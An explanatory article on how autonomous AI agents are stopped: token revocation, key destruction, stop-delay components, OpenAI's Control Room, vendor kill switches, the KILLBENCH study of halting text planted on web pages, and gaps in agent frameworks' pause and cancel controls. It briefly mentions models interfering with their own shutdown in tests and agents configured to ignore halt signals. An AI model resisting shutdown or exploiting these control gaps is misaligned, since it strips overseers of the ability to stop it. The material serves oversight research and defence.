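# Stopping and Revoking Autonomous AI Agents: Policy Decisions and Cryptographic Keys

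## What stopping an autonomous agent means

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools, log in to services, keep notes, and hand jobs to other programs. Stopping an agent means bringing it to a point where it can cause no further change in the outside world. The usual term in public debate for a means of doing this is "kill switch". The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt those systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects to the term because it suggests a single decisive act that takes a machine from running to not running.

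Engineers have two broad ways of stopping an agent. In a policy-based stop, the agent's software has to request approval from a component before an action or a model call, and that component denies the request. In a cryptographic stop, the agent can't proceed because a credential or key it needs has expired or been invalidated or destroyed. Most working systems combine the two.

### The parts of an agent

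A model on its own only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, connects it to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions it can take, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. The joint guidance in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) adds external data sources, memory and planning workflows to the list, and a separate notice from the Centre (2026) points out that some agents create subtasks or sub-agents. Anyone stopping an agent therefore has to consider its saved state and its delegated work, meaning the sub-agents, jobs and services to which it has passed some of its authority. The agent also holds credentials, which it presents to prove who it is or what it may do.

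Suppose a company lets an agent buy spare parts. The agent's harness runs on a company server. It presents an access token that is valid for 15 minutes and fetches a new one before the old one expires. It signs payment orders with a key held in a hardware module, which signs on request and never releases the key. The agent has started one sub-agent, which compares suppliers' offers and has its own token. The payment service has already accepted one signed payment, which is waiting in its queue. The agent's memory, which includes notes on prices and past orders, is stored encrypted on a disk.

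Now an operator kills the process on the server. This stops the harness, so the model receives no more prompts from it. Any program that holds a copy of the token can still use it until its 15 minutes run out. The sub-agent keeps running because it has its own process. The hardware module will still sign for any other program that has access to it. The memory remains on the disk, and any process that can decrypt it can still use it. The payment still goes out when it is due.

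Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. Carriers include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, reservations and retry records. In a case they construct, the remote service confirms a cancellation, the operator revokes the token that started the work, and the local process exits. But a queue had accepted a message before any of this happened, so a remote worker can still turn an existing reservation into a real transaction. The agent has not stopped, even though all three observations are correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a related failure as a separate risk, in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running unmonitored. It attributes this to gaps in how organisations manage agents'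 identities and life cycles.

Ending an agent's process changes neither its authority nor its permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for the whole range of resources that a party may reach and effects that it may produce, and "permission" for one specific operation that a policy allows. An operator who stops an agent wants to reach quiescence, the state in which the withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new effect. This is a narrower aim than halting all activity on every machine. Under Zhu and Wang's definition, a shared worker may continue under another party's authority, and the stop does not undo effects that the agent has already committed.

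### Tokens, keys and the places that check them

A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, so a copy works as well as the original. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) represents an agent's permission to use a tool as five items: who issued it, which agent holds it, which tool the agent may call, what it may do there, and when the permission expires.

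A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a number that depends on both the key and the exact message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. A certificate ties a public key to a name for a fixed period and is signed by an authority that the checking party trusts. An encryption key makes data unreadable and, in the simplest schemes, makes it readable again. The purchasing agent uses a signing key for its payments and an encryption key for its memory, and losing one has no effect on the other.

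A credential matters only where some component checks it. The enforcement point is where a system allows or refuses a request, and it may be a gateway between the agent and its tools, the tool server, or the inference engine that runs the model. A stop at an enforcement point covers everything the agent can do only if every path to an effect passes through that point, a condition called complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang note that this condition is hard to meet for agents, since a single action can set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services.

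Designers must also decide what happens when the enforcement point cannot reach the component that decides whether to allow a request. The system can fail open, letting requests through, or fail closed, refusing them. Failing closed is safer for stopping an agent, but an outage then halts every healthy agent along with the bad one. Liu and colleagues warn that counting only the forbidden calls that got through can hide this disruption.

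Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, and Perez concludes that stopping an agent requires layers outside it that do not depend on its cooperation.

### From pause to decommissioning

The words for stopping an agent differ in what the operator takes away and whether the stop can be reversed, though people use several of them interchangeably.

| Word | What the operator does | In the case of the purchasing agent | The way back |
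|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the work, leaves authority and saved state alone | The harness sends the model no more prompts; the token and the signing key still work | Resume the same run |
| Suspend | Puts the agent's authority on hold | The payment service refuses new orders from the agent until further notice | Lift the hold |
| Revoke | Declares a credential or permission invalid before it expires | The issuer cancels the 15-minute token | None for that token, though the issuer can grant another |
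| Destroy | Erases every usable copy of a key | The hardware module wipes the signing key, or the company wipes the key to the memory | None; a new key cannot decrypt the old memory |
| Decommission | Retires the agent for good | The company closes the agent's accounts, ends the sub-agent, settles the queued payment and files the logs | Build and approve a new deployment |

Pausing is the mildest of these and the easiest to overestimate, since a paused agent and its delegates keep all their authority. Decommissioning, the most drastic, ends an agent's authority without undoing its influence. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired AI systems can go on affecting behaviour, decisions and trust in an organisation after it has removed the model.

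### Where the two families overlap

Revocation makes policy and cryptography hard to separate in practice. Revoking a token changes a record at the issuer but does not alter copies of the token, whose signatures remain valid. The agent loses access only when the services that accept the token receive notice of the revocation and act on it.

Liu and colleagues break this path into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, a transmitter queues a notice, the receiving system acknowledges it, that system stores it, every gateway starts to refuse the token, and no effect gets through during a set period of observation. The first four can succeed while a gateway still accepts the token based on its own stored copy of the permission. So although revocation acts on a credential, it works like a policy check, because a component must look something up and refuse the request. *Law at the Speed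 of AI* (2026) emphasizes that legal revocation need not rely on the agent's cooperation, because it invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents. That is an advantage over asking the agent to stop, but the operator still relies on every service that checks those credentials.

Expiry doesn't require a revocation message because the end date is part of the token or certificate. A service that checks this date against a correct clock will refuse an expired credential even if its connection to the issuer has been down for hours. But the purchasing agent's harness fetches a new token every 15 minutes, so expiry stops the agent only if the issuer refuses to renew the token, which is again a policy decision.

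Destroying the keys goes further, because it doesn't require verifiers to do anything differently. The agent can't sign anything new without its private key, and its memory can't be read without the decryption key. But this only works if no other copy of the keys exists, and it doesn't invalidate existing signatures, including the one on the queued payment.

Policy checks also depend on how access to the keys is controlled. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment protocol for agents in which every signature request must pass a policy engine before it reaches the module that holds the keys. The paper states that this guarantee would be void if an agent could call the signing functions directly. Keeping the key inside the module does not prevent this, because the agent could get anything signed without extracting the key. The policy check is therefore effective only if the surrounding system blocks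 every other way to use the key.

Perez instead distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which collapse its permissions or tool access. This distinction is useful for judging how much access an agent loses, but less useful for judging how quickly the agent loses it, which depends on how the refusal comes about.

### How long a stop takes

The stop delay is the time from the start of unwanted behaviour to the last effect that the agent can commit. It has five parts:

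stop delay = detection + decision + propagation + cached permission + work in flight

Detection lasts until someone or something notices the behaviour. Decision lasts until a person or an automatic rule orders the stop. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach the enforcement points. Cached permission is the time an enforcement point keeps using an earlier approval, which it stored to avoid another lookup. Work in flight covers requests that other systems have already accepted.

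The sum is an upper limit, because the parts can overlap. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a broker that checks certificates before executing agents' requests. The broker polled for new revocations every five seconds and cached the answers for five seconds. The two timers add up to ten seconds, but the longest delay between a revocation and complete refusal was 5.2 seconds. The mean was 2.6 seconds, about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations arrive at random moments between polls. When cut off from the revocation service, the broker failed closed, refusing requests once its cached answers expired.

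Policy-based stops can shorten most parts of the sum. A gateway that handles every call is a good place to detect odd behaviour, and a practitioner quoted by IT Brew suggests watching there for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. An automatic rule at the same gateway can cut the decision time to almost nothing. Propagation and caching delays shrink if the gateway checks the stop state on every action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that works this way, taking effect on the agent's next action without waiting for a credential to expire. However, every request then requires a lookup, which must add very little overhead. This is why large systems cache, and why OpenAI's Control Room, a service that can cut research jobs off from its models, takes up to 35 seconds to do so, as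 ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports.

Cryptographic stops have a more mixed effect. Revocation requires detection and a decision, like any other order, and must then reach the services that verify the credential. Expiry replaces the delays from propagation and caching with the credential's remaining lifetime. This is usually slower, but the delay has a known limit if services do not rely on cached approvals after the credential expires. Where renewal requires a fresh approval, expiry can also work without detection or a decision to stop the agent, because even an agent that nobody has noticed loses its access. Destroying a key removes the need to notify verifiers, but the order must still reach every device that holds a copy.

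Work already in progress is the hardest thing for both families to stop. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that preventing the request's effect requires coordination with the service executing it.

A hypothetical timeline shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose the purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong parts at 10:00, a monitor raises the alarm at 10:04, and the officer on duty orders a stop at 10:06. The queued payment is due at 10:40.

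If every order passes through a gateway that receives stop commands within five seconds and caches permissions for thirty seconds, the last wrong order goes through no later than 10:06:35. If the officer can only tell the issuer to stop renewing the token, and the harness fetched a new one just before that, wrong orders can continue until almost 10:21. If the officer has the hardware module erase the signing key at 10:06, the agent can sign no more payments, but it can still place any order that requires only a token. The sub-agent has its own token and keeps working for as long as someone renews it, unless the stop covers that token too. In each case, the queued payment leaves at 10:40 unless the payment service withdraws it or rechecks the agent's authority before paying.

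## Cutting off the model, the machine or the network

An agent needs a model to choose its next step, a machine to run its harness and a network to reach the services it acts on. An operator can cut off any one of these without revoking the agent's credentials. Several companies released systems that do this in the autumn of 2026, and the best documented of them cuts off the model.

### OpenAI's Control Room

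OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. The system tracks every job that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of them. OpenAI's announcement on X, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), gives the time limit as "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". OpenAI also published a longer post, which Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* covers in the most detail.

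The system links three components. The workload is the job itself, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing run. The inference engine is the model running on its chips. The Control Room service keeps the list of jobs and determines which of them may continue. One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, so shutting down an engine would hit innocent jobs and might miss part of the guilty one. Control Room gets around this by giving each job an identifier:

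1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the engine along with its request.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces the output if the answer is yes.
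5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. At the next check the answer is no, and the engine refuses the request. The same happens on every other engine and with every other model.

OpenAI put the stop on the code paths that lead to the models rather than in the job's code. These paths are few and centrally managed, whereas researchers write the job's code themselves and change it often, as *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains. A check on the paths works even if the experiment's code is broken. It also comes close to complete mediation for model output, provided that nobody runs an engine without the check. According to Diario TI, OpenAI continuously sweeps for such engines, whether someone started them by accident or on purpose.

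Stopping single jobs is more precise than what OpenAI could do in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident that July, OpenAI paused frontier model inference for a whole class of research runs, including those that could execute code.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

The delay comes from a cache of approvals, which the engines use to avoid a lookup for every request. A job approved just before the stop order can keep using the model until its cached approval expires. A job with an older approval loses access sooner, so 35 seconds is the maximum delay.

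If a job sends 200 requests per second and an engine may reuse an approval for the full 35 seconds, the cache replaces 7,000 lookups with one. In the worst case, however, the engine answers 7,000 more requests after someone has ordered the stop. OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. This would require either a lookup for every request or a way to push stop orders to the engines so that they discard stored approvals at once.

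OpenAI's 35-second figure measures the time from when Control Room receives the stop order to when "further progress is no longer possible", according to the definition quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* (2026). The figure includes the propagation and cached permission parts of the stop delay, but not detection or decision.

Those can take far longer. The Next Web (2026) reported that at the beginning of September, alerts at OpenAI still went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In an incident that same month, Diario TI reports, a monitor (a second model that reviews what the model in training does) raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically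 but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of that time. A working link between the monitor and Control Room could have prevented most of the delay, but a faster switch does not help staff agree on whether to use it.

OpenAI now lets the monitor send stop orders to Control Room directly, depending on how severe the problem is. The company has not said how long an order takes to arrive after the monitor or a person notices a problem.

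Control Room fails closed. If the service goes down because of a bug or tampering, the engines refuse all requests until it is back. Otherwise, disabling Control Room would disable every stop. An outage therefore stops research along with everything else, so The Indian Express is misleading when it presents this as a way for Control Room to keep functioning when it goes down. Stored approvals presumably remain usable until they run out, as they did in the tests of the Sovereign Execution Broker. When OpenAI made the announcement, the fail-closed mode was already active for research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

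All of these figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has not published independent test results, how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms probably matters most, because it determines how much OpenAI can leave to the monitor before researchers start to resent it. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can already take down models quickly on the separate infrastructure that serves its customers, but gives no times.

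### What keeps running without the model

When Control Room stops a job, the job's own code keeps running, as ETV Bharat notes. The code can still request output, but the engine will refuse. This matters a great deal for an agent with accounts and money. It may not matter much in a training experiment, although a script that the agent launched earlier could keep running too.

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent has put the same kind of check in front of its model. The officer on duty orders the stop at 10:06, and the model produces its last output for the agent no later than 10:06:35. The harness is still running on its server, and the agent's five other parts are in the following state.

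| Part | Can it still cause an effect? |
|---|---|
| Access token | Yes. The harness can use it for any instruction it received before the cut, and if a timer triggers the renewal, the harness will keep fetching new tokens. |
| Signing key | Yes. The hardware module signs whatever the harness, or any other program with access, submits to it. |
| Sub-agent | Only if it can still reach a model, or has instructions left to carry out. |
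| Queued payment | Yes. It leaves at 10:40. |
| Encrypted memory | Not by itself, but a new run could load it and continue the work. |

Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but the harness, the code that carries out the model's instructions, can still act on earlier ones. A single reply can contain several instructions, and the harness often retries a failed request without calling the model again. If the model's last reply contained instructions to place ten orders, the harness can place all ten after the cutoff.

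If the designers gave the sub-agent the same identifier as the main agent, it loses access to the model when the main agent does. If it registered as a separate job or uses a model from another provider, the officer has to find it and stop it separately.

### Gateways, hosts and separate hardware

A gateway between the agent and its tools can catch the ten orders that a model cut-off misses. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" for Falcon Guardian, its product for finding and monitoring agents inside a business. CrowdStrike says that when an authorised administrator triggers the switch, it stops the agent, prevents it from launching again on chosen machines, cuts off its access to the business's network and records each action in an audit trail.

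In its press release, CrowdStrike promises to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", which would mean ending the process on the laptop or server, but later specifies that the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the machine itself. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as planned next. For now, then, an agent may keep running on its machine after the gateway has blocked it. It could still change local files and reach any service to which it has a route around the gateway. The press release gives no figure for the delay before endpoint termination.

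For the purchasing agent, cutting off the network would do more than cutting off the model. The harness could no longer submit orders from its server, even with a valid token and a hardware module that would still sign. The cut would not affect copies of the token on other machines, a sub-agent running elsewhere or the queued payment.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, itself a security vendor, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Some products try to automate that judgement. Trust3 AI's switch, for example, can trigger when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold (TechRadar, *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*). This is faster than waiting for a person to decide, but the decision then depends entirely on the score.

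NVIDIA's cut-off, Sentry, runs on separate hardware so that it keeps working even if the agent's machine is compromised. That hardware is the BlueField-4, a processor for network and security tasks. In NVIDIA's reference design, it sits on the path between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). NVIDIA launched Sentry in September 2026 together with OpenShell, open-source software that isolates agents and restricts their access to files and networks. Sentry only works on supported hardware, while others can adapt OpenShell to their own platforms.

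According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry observes an agent in two ways. A proxy decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with the operator's rules. A second program inspects the memory of the agent's environment from outside, which helps detect, for instance, that the software running there is no longer what the operator approved. If something violates the rules, Sentry can block the agent's access or cut its communication.

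NVIDIA claims that this takes milliseconds. Nobody has independently confirmed this so far, but it is plausible. Sentry's speed isn't directly comparable with Control Room's, because the two systems do different things. Sentry applies rules that the operator wrote in advance, on the same device that does the blocking, so no order has to travel. Control Room has to get a new decision from one central service to every engine in a research infrastructure. To stop an agent for a reason that Sentry's rules don't cover, an operator would still have to notice the problem and send an order to the device. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise bad behaviour.

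An operator can also cut off network access permanently. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach, and that it has put barriers around its research systems that cut entire clusters off from the internet. Such a barrier works without anyone having to detect a problem or order a stop. The purchasing agent could not do its job behind one because it has to reach suppliers.

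The cut-off could also be built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A chip without one would stop computing, whatever software it was running. If each authorisation covered a whole chip for weeks at a time, this method would be much slower than a gateway, and much blunter because one chip may serve many agents.

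### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

All of these methods require control over the agent's model, machine or network. The owner of a website that someone else's agent is misusing controls none of these, but does control the text on the site, which the agent has to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces the KILLBENCH benchmark, which tests whether text on a web page can make a harmful agent halt.

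The researchers gave agents 550 harmful prompts in eight categories, from collecting personal data to harassment, on seven websites built for the test. They disguised the prompts using ten styles, because many models refuse openly harmful requests before visiting a page. They also used 250 harmless tasks as a control. They tested four kinds of agent: an ordinary text-based one, one that also processes images, one whose operator had told it in advance to ignore any signal to halt, and one built on a model stripped of its safety training. The first three kinds ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and the last on a modified Qwen3.5.

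The halting text always appeared on the second page that the agent visited. Lee and colleagues counted a success only if the agent stopped on first encountering the text, before any harmful action. Since some agents refuse on their own before they get that far, the main measure leaves those out:

conditional halt rate = share that halt at the text / (1 − share that refuse beforehand)

If 60 of 100 agents refuse at the outset and 30 of the remaining 40 halt at the text, the conditional rate is 75%. Without any text, GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful prompts and Gemma4 completed 99.5%.

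The benchmark compares four kinds of text. For each, the table gives the mean conditional halt rate across all agents and models, and the share of harmless tasks that an agent based on GPT-5.2 still completed with the text in place.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a learned text that leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
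| A direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning that cites real statutes | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A character string optimised by computer to provoke refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

In the best case, an image-processing agent based on Grok-4.3, AutoGuard reached a halt rate of 98.1%. Halting agents from outside is therefore possible, but the average rates are poor, and the two texts that work best on harmful agents also stop most harmless ones. The direct command amounts to a ban on all agents. Even AutoGuard lowers the success rate of harmless agents by 56.7 percentage points, while halting 50.0% of harmful agents on GPT-5.2 (the total here includes agents that refused beforehand). That is a loss of 1.13 points for each point of halting, the best ratio of the four.

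The results vary so much because nothing enforces the stop. The text on a page is just input, and the agent halts only if the model responds to it by halting, whereas a gateway refuses a request whatever the agent does. Averaged over all four texts, the conditional rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. AutoGuard's unconditional rate on Grok-4.3 fell from 71.3% to 31.1% when the operator had told the agent to ignore halt signals. The legal warning stopped only 0.16% of the agents without safety training, while AutoGuard halted 39.5%. The method is therefore weakest against someone who has prepared an agent to resist it, which is when a site owner would need it most.

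Real rates are likely to be lower still. An agent may never open the page with the text, or its software may remove the text before the model receives it. If only half of the agents received AutoGuard's text, its average rate of 47% would fall to about 24%. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, tested the effect on harmless tasks with only one model, and measured whether agents halted, not whether they did damage.

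To limit harm to legitimate agents, they suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms. In the long run, they would prefer an authenticated channel through which site owners can tell agents what is allowed. Until then, site owners who need certainty have to refuse the requests at their own servers. This works without the agent's cooperation, but it protects only that one site, and the agent can still go to others.

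## Pausing, cancelling and blocking actions

Operators often want to stop one action or job without cutting the agent off entirely. Developers often build a harness on an agent framework, a software library that schedules the agent's steps and calls its tools. These frameworks have built-in stop controls. An approval gate pauses the run before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. Cancellation ends a run in progress, and a timeout ends a run that passes its deadline.

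Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully justified assumptions such as an officer's belief that clicking "reject" on a payment means the company has not paid.

### What a stop control seems to promise

Khan breaks the assumption down into four clauses:

1. Approval: no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision.
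2. Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and continues.
4. Cancellation and timeout: once the caller sees that the run has stopped, nothing further from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can't undo it on its own. An email reaches that point when it is handed over for delivery, not when it is drafted.

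No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the clauses from the names of the controls and from how vendors describe them. For example, the documentation of LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, presents its approval gate as a way to "pause graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow, not just one branch. Khan therefore describes a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs. One expectation is plainly wrong, because LangGraph's documentation warns that a paused step restarts from the beginning.

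### Four ways in which the controls fail

The main tests used ordinary functions in place of an AI model. For each failure, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it and decided in advance what would count as a failure. Each "effect" was a log entry, so the order of events was easy to check. Such tests show that a framework permits a failure, but not how often the failure happens in practice.

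| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during a pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
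| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Lands before a late timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with non-blocking tools | Yes |

The failure during a pause is the most serious, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Frameworks run independent actions in parallel to save time. Suppose the purchasing agent's model requests two actions in one reply: a €9,000 order from a new supplier, which needs approval, and an email that ends the contract with the old one. The gate pauses only the order. The email goes out while the officer is reading the request, and if the officer then rejects the order, the company has no supplier.

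To test which effects still happen while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval gate each. All 577 effects in parallel with the gate in the same step happened during the pause. None of the 363 effects after the gate on its own path happened during the pause, nor did any of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step.

Khan also reproduced the failure with a real network request. A LangGraph workflow started two branches at once. One branch asked for approval while the other sent a request to a local web server. A script standing in for the operator denied approval. Khan then ran the same workflow with his own fix, an external gate called SoundGate.

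| Time | LangGraph alone | LangGraph with SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | One branch pauses for approval; the other branch's request reaches the server | One branch pauses for approval; SoundGate holds the other branch's request |
| 512 ms | The script rejects, too late | The script rejects, and SoundGate refuses the request |
| Result | One request delivered | No request delivered |

The 512 milliseconds is only how long the script took to reject. A faster operator could not have stopped the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. When Khan varied the pause between zero and two seconds, the action still completed in all 20 runs at every setting.

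LangGraph saves a paused run's state, waits for the decision and then executes the interrupted step again from its first line, which repeats any actions the step took before the pause. If that step pays a deposit and then asks for approval of the full order, approving the order makes the agent pay the deposit twice. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by keeping the results of finished work.

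Whether cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt a function that gives up control while it waits, and such tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. If a function blocks its own thread, Python can't interrupt it, so the tool runs to the end and commits its effect even though the framework reports the run as cancelled. In JavaScript, even non-blocking functions keep running after cancellation. An operator who sees "cancelled" therefore can't tell whether the tool stopped.

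The frameworks differ most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a run in the versions tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, but effects still occurred after it passed. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the tool has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the effect isn't prevented. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This is probably the best of these approaches when a tool can't be interrupted, because the developer learns about the problem before the agent does any work.

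Switching to a sturdier workflow engine solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records every completed action so it doesn't have to repeat any. Actions no longer ran twice, but a parallel action still took effect during a pause, and others took effect after cancellations and timeouts. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee against this. A tool that regularly reported its progress to the engine received the cancellation and stopped in time.

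### How often a pause leaks

An action can take effect during a pause only if the model requests it together with another action. Khan tested how often this happens with four live models on LangGraph, running each model 100 times on each of three tasks. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, where an action took effect during the pause in 121 and 143 of 300 runs.

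The 18% figure measures how readily these models request actions in parallel when a task invites it, not how often approvals fail in practice. Khan picked the three tasks because they had provoked parallel requests before, and he put the approval request and the sensitive action on separate branches of the workflow. That made a leak almost certain whenever a model made a parallel request, and one occurred every time. GPT-4o, which made parallel requests most often, dates from 2024.

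The results are much better on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined several changes in 9 of its 52 replies that contained a sensitive action, while Claude never did.

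But this caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consisted of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Jobs with several changes are not rare. In τ-bench, the reference solutions require at least two changes in 39% of retail tasks and 30% of airline tasks. The framework does not force the model to take one step at a time, so an operator who expects this is relying only on the model's tendency to do so.

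Public bug reports support some of these findings better than others. Khan found 13 relevant incidents across three projects. Six involve repeated actions, two involve work that continued after cancellation, and five involve problems with parallel approval requests. In none of those five did the report describe an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is possible but hard to check.

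One independent researcher did all of this work, and he wrote both the tests and the repair that did best in them. He supplies the code and raw results, and anyone can rerun the main tests without access to a model, but he did the reported repeat runs on other machines himself. Several other developers have reproduced one related fault that Khan had reported, a LangGraph bug in which a badly timed crash makes an action run twice.

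### Holding every action at an external gate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can make every branch that has effects wait until the person has decided, which slows it down. It can let some effects through during the pause. Or it can send every effect to a component outside the parallel schedule that releases each one only when permitted. τ-bench's own agent avoids the problem crudely, by discarding all but the first tool call in each reply.

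SoundGate takes the third option. It runs as a separate program, and a short piece of code around each tool, the wrapper, has to ask it for permission before acting. The wrapper sends the name of the run and a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 512". The key must stay the same if the framework tries the action again. SoundGate then goes through five checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
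2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action and remembers that it did.

Khan calls the first check a fence. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the fence stops it from sending its payment. The framework's faults remain, but they no longer matter for actions that pass through the gate. Lookups don't have to pass through it, so the agent can keep reading and planning while an order waits. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked.

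Developers have to choose the keys carefully, because SoundGate can't detect a repeated payment if the wrapper creates a new key for each attempt. If two different orders share a key, it refuses the second one. This second mistake is less dangerous because somebody will notice the missing order.

SoundGate is a policy-based stop, but it also depends on cryptography. When authentication is on, SoundGate ignores any approval or rejection that lacks a valid code computed from the decision and a secret key. Someone who steals the key could approve anything on hold.

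A hold has no built-in time limit. Khan addresses this with a small extra program that rejects an action if nobody has decided on it by a deadline, and a later approval can't revive the rejected action. The system fails closed, meaning that the wrapper does not act if SoundGate is unreachable.

SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released, so it wouldn't stop the purchasing agent's queued payment either. Each stage of a multi-stage action needs its own check. If a shop reserves money on a customer's card and collects it later, rejecting the collection leaves the reservation in place.

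### What Khan verified, and what the gate costs

Khan used formal verification, meaning machine-checked proofs and exhaustive searches, to show that a simplified model of SoundGate's logic follows the gate's rules. One tool proved this for requests that arrive one after another. Another searched every state that the model can reach with a limited number of runs and actions in any order, up to 74.8 million states, and found no violation. A third extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

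To check that the real program matched the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and compared the answers, which never differed. He also tested the program directly for errors that occur when two requests arrive at the same moment. This testing was thorough, but it does not prove that the program is correct. The tests uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

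SoundGate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench episodes with the gate and 20 without. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3, in episodes that lasted over half a minute. The agent's success differed between the two conditions in eight episodes, and in five of those it succeeded only without the gate. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is plausible since the gate refused nothing, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small drop in the agent's success rate.

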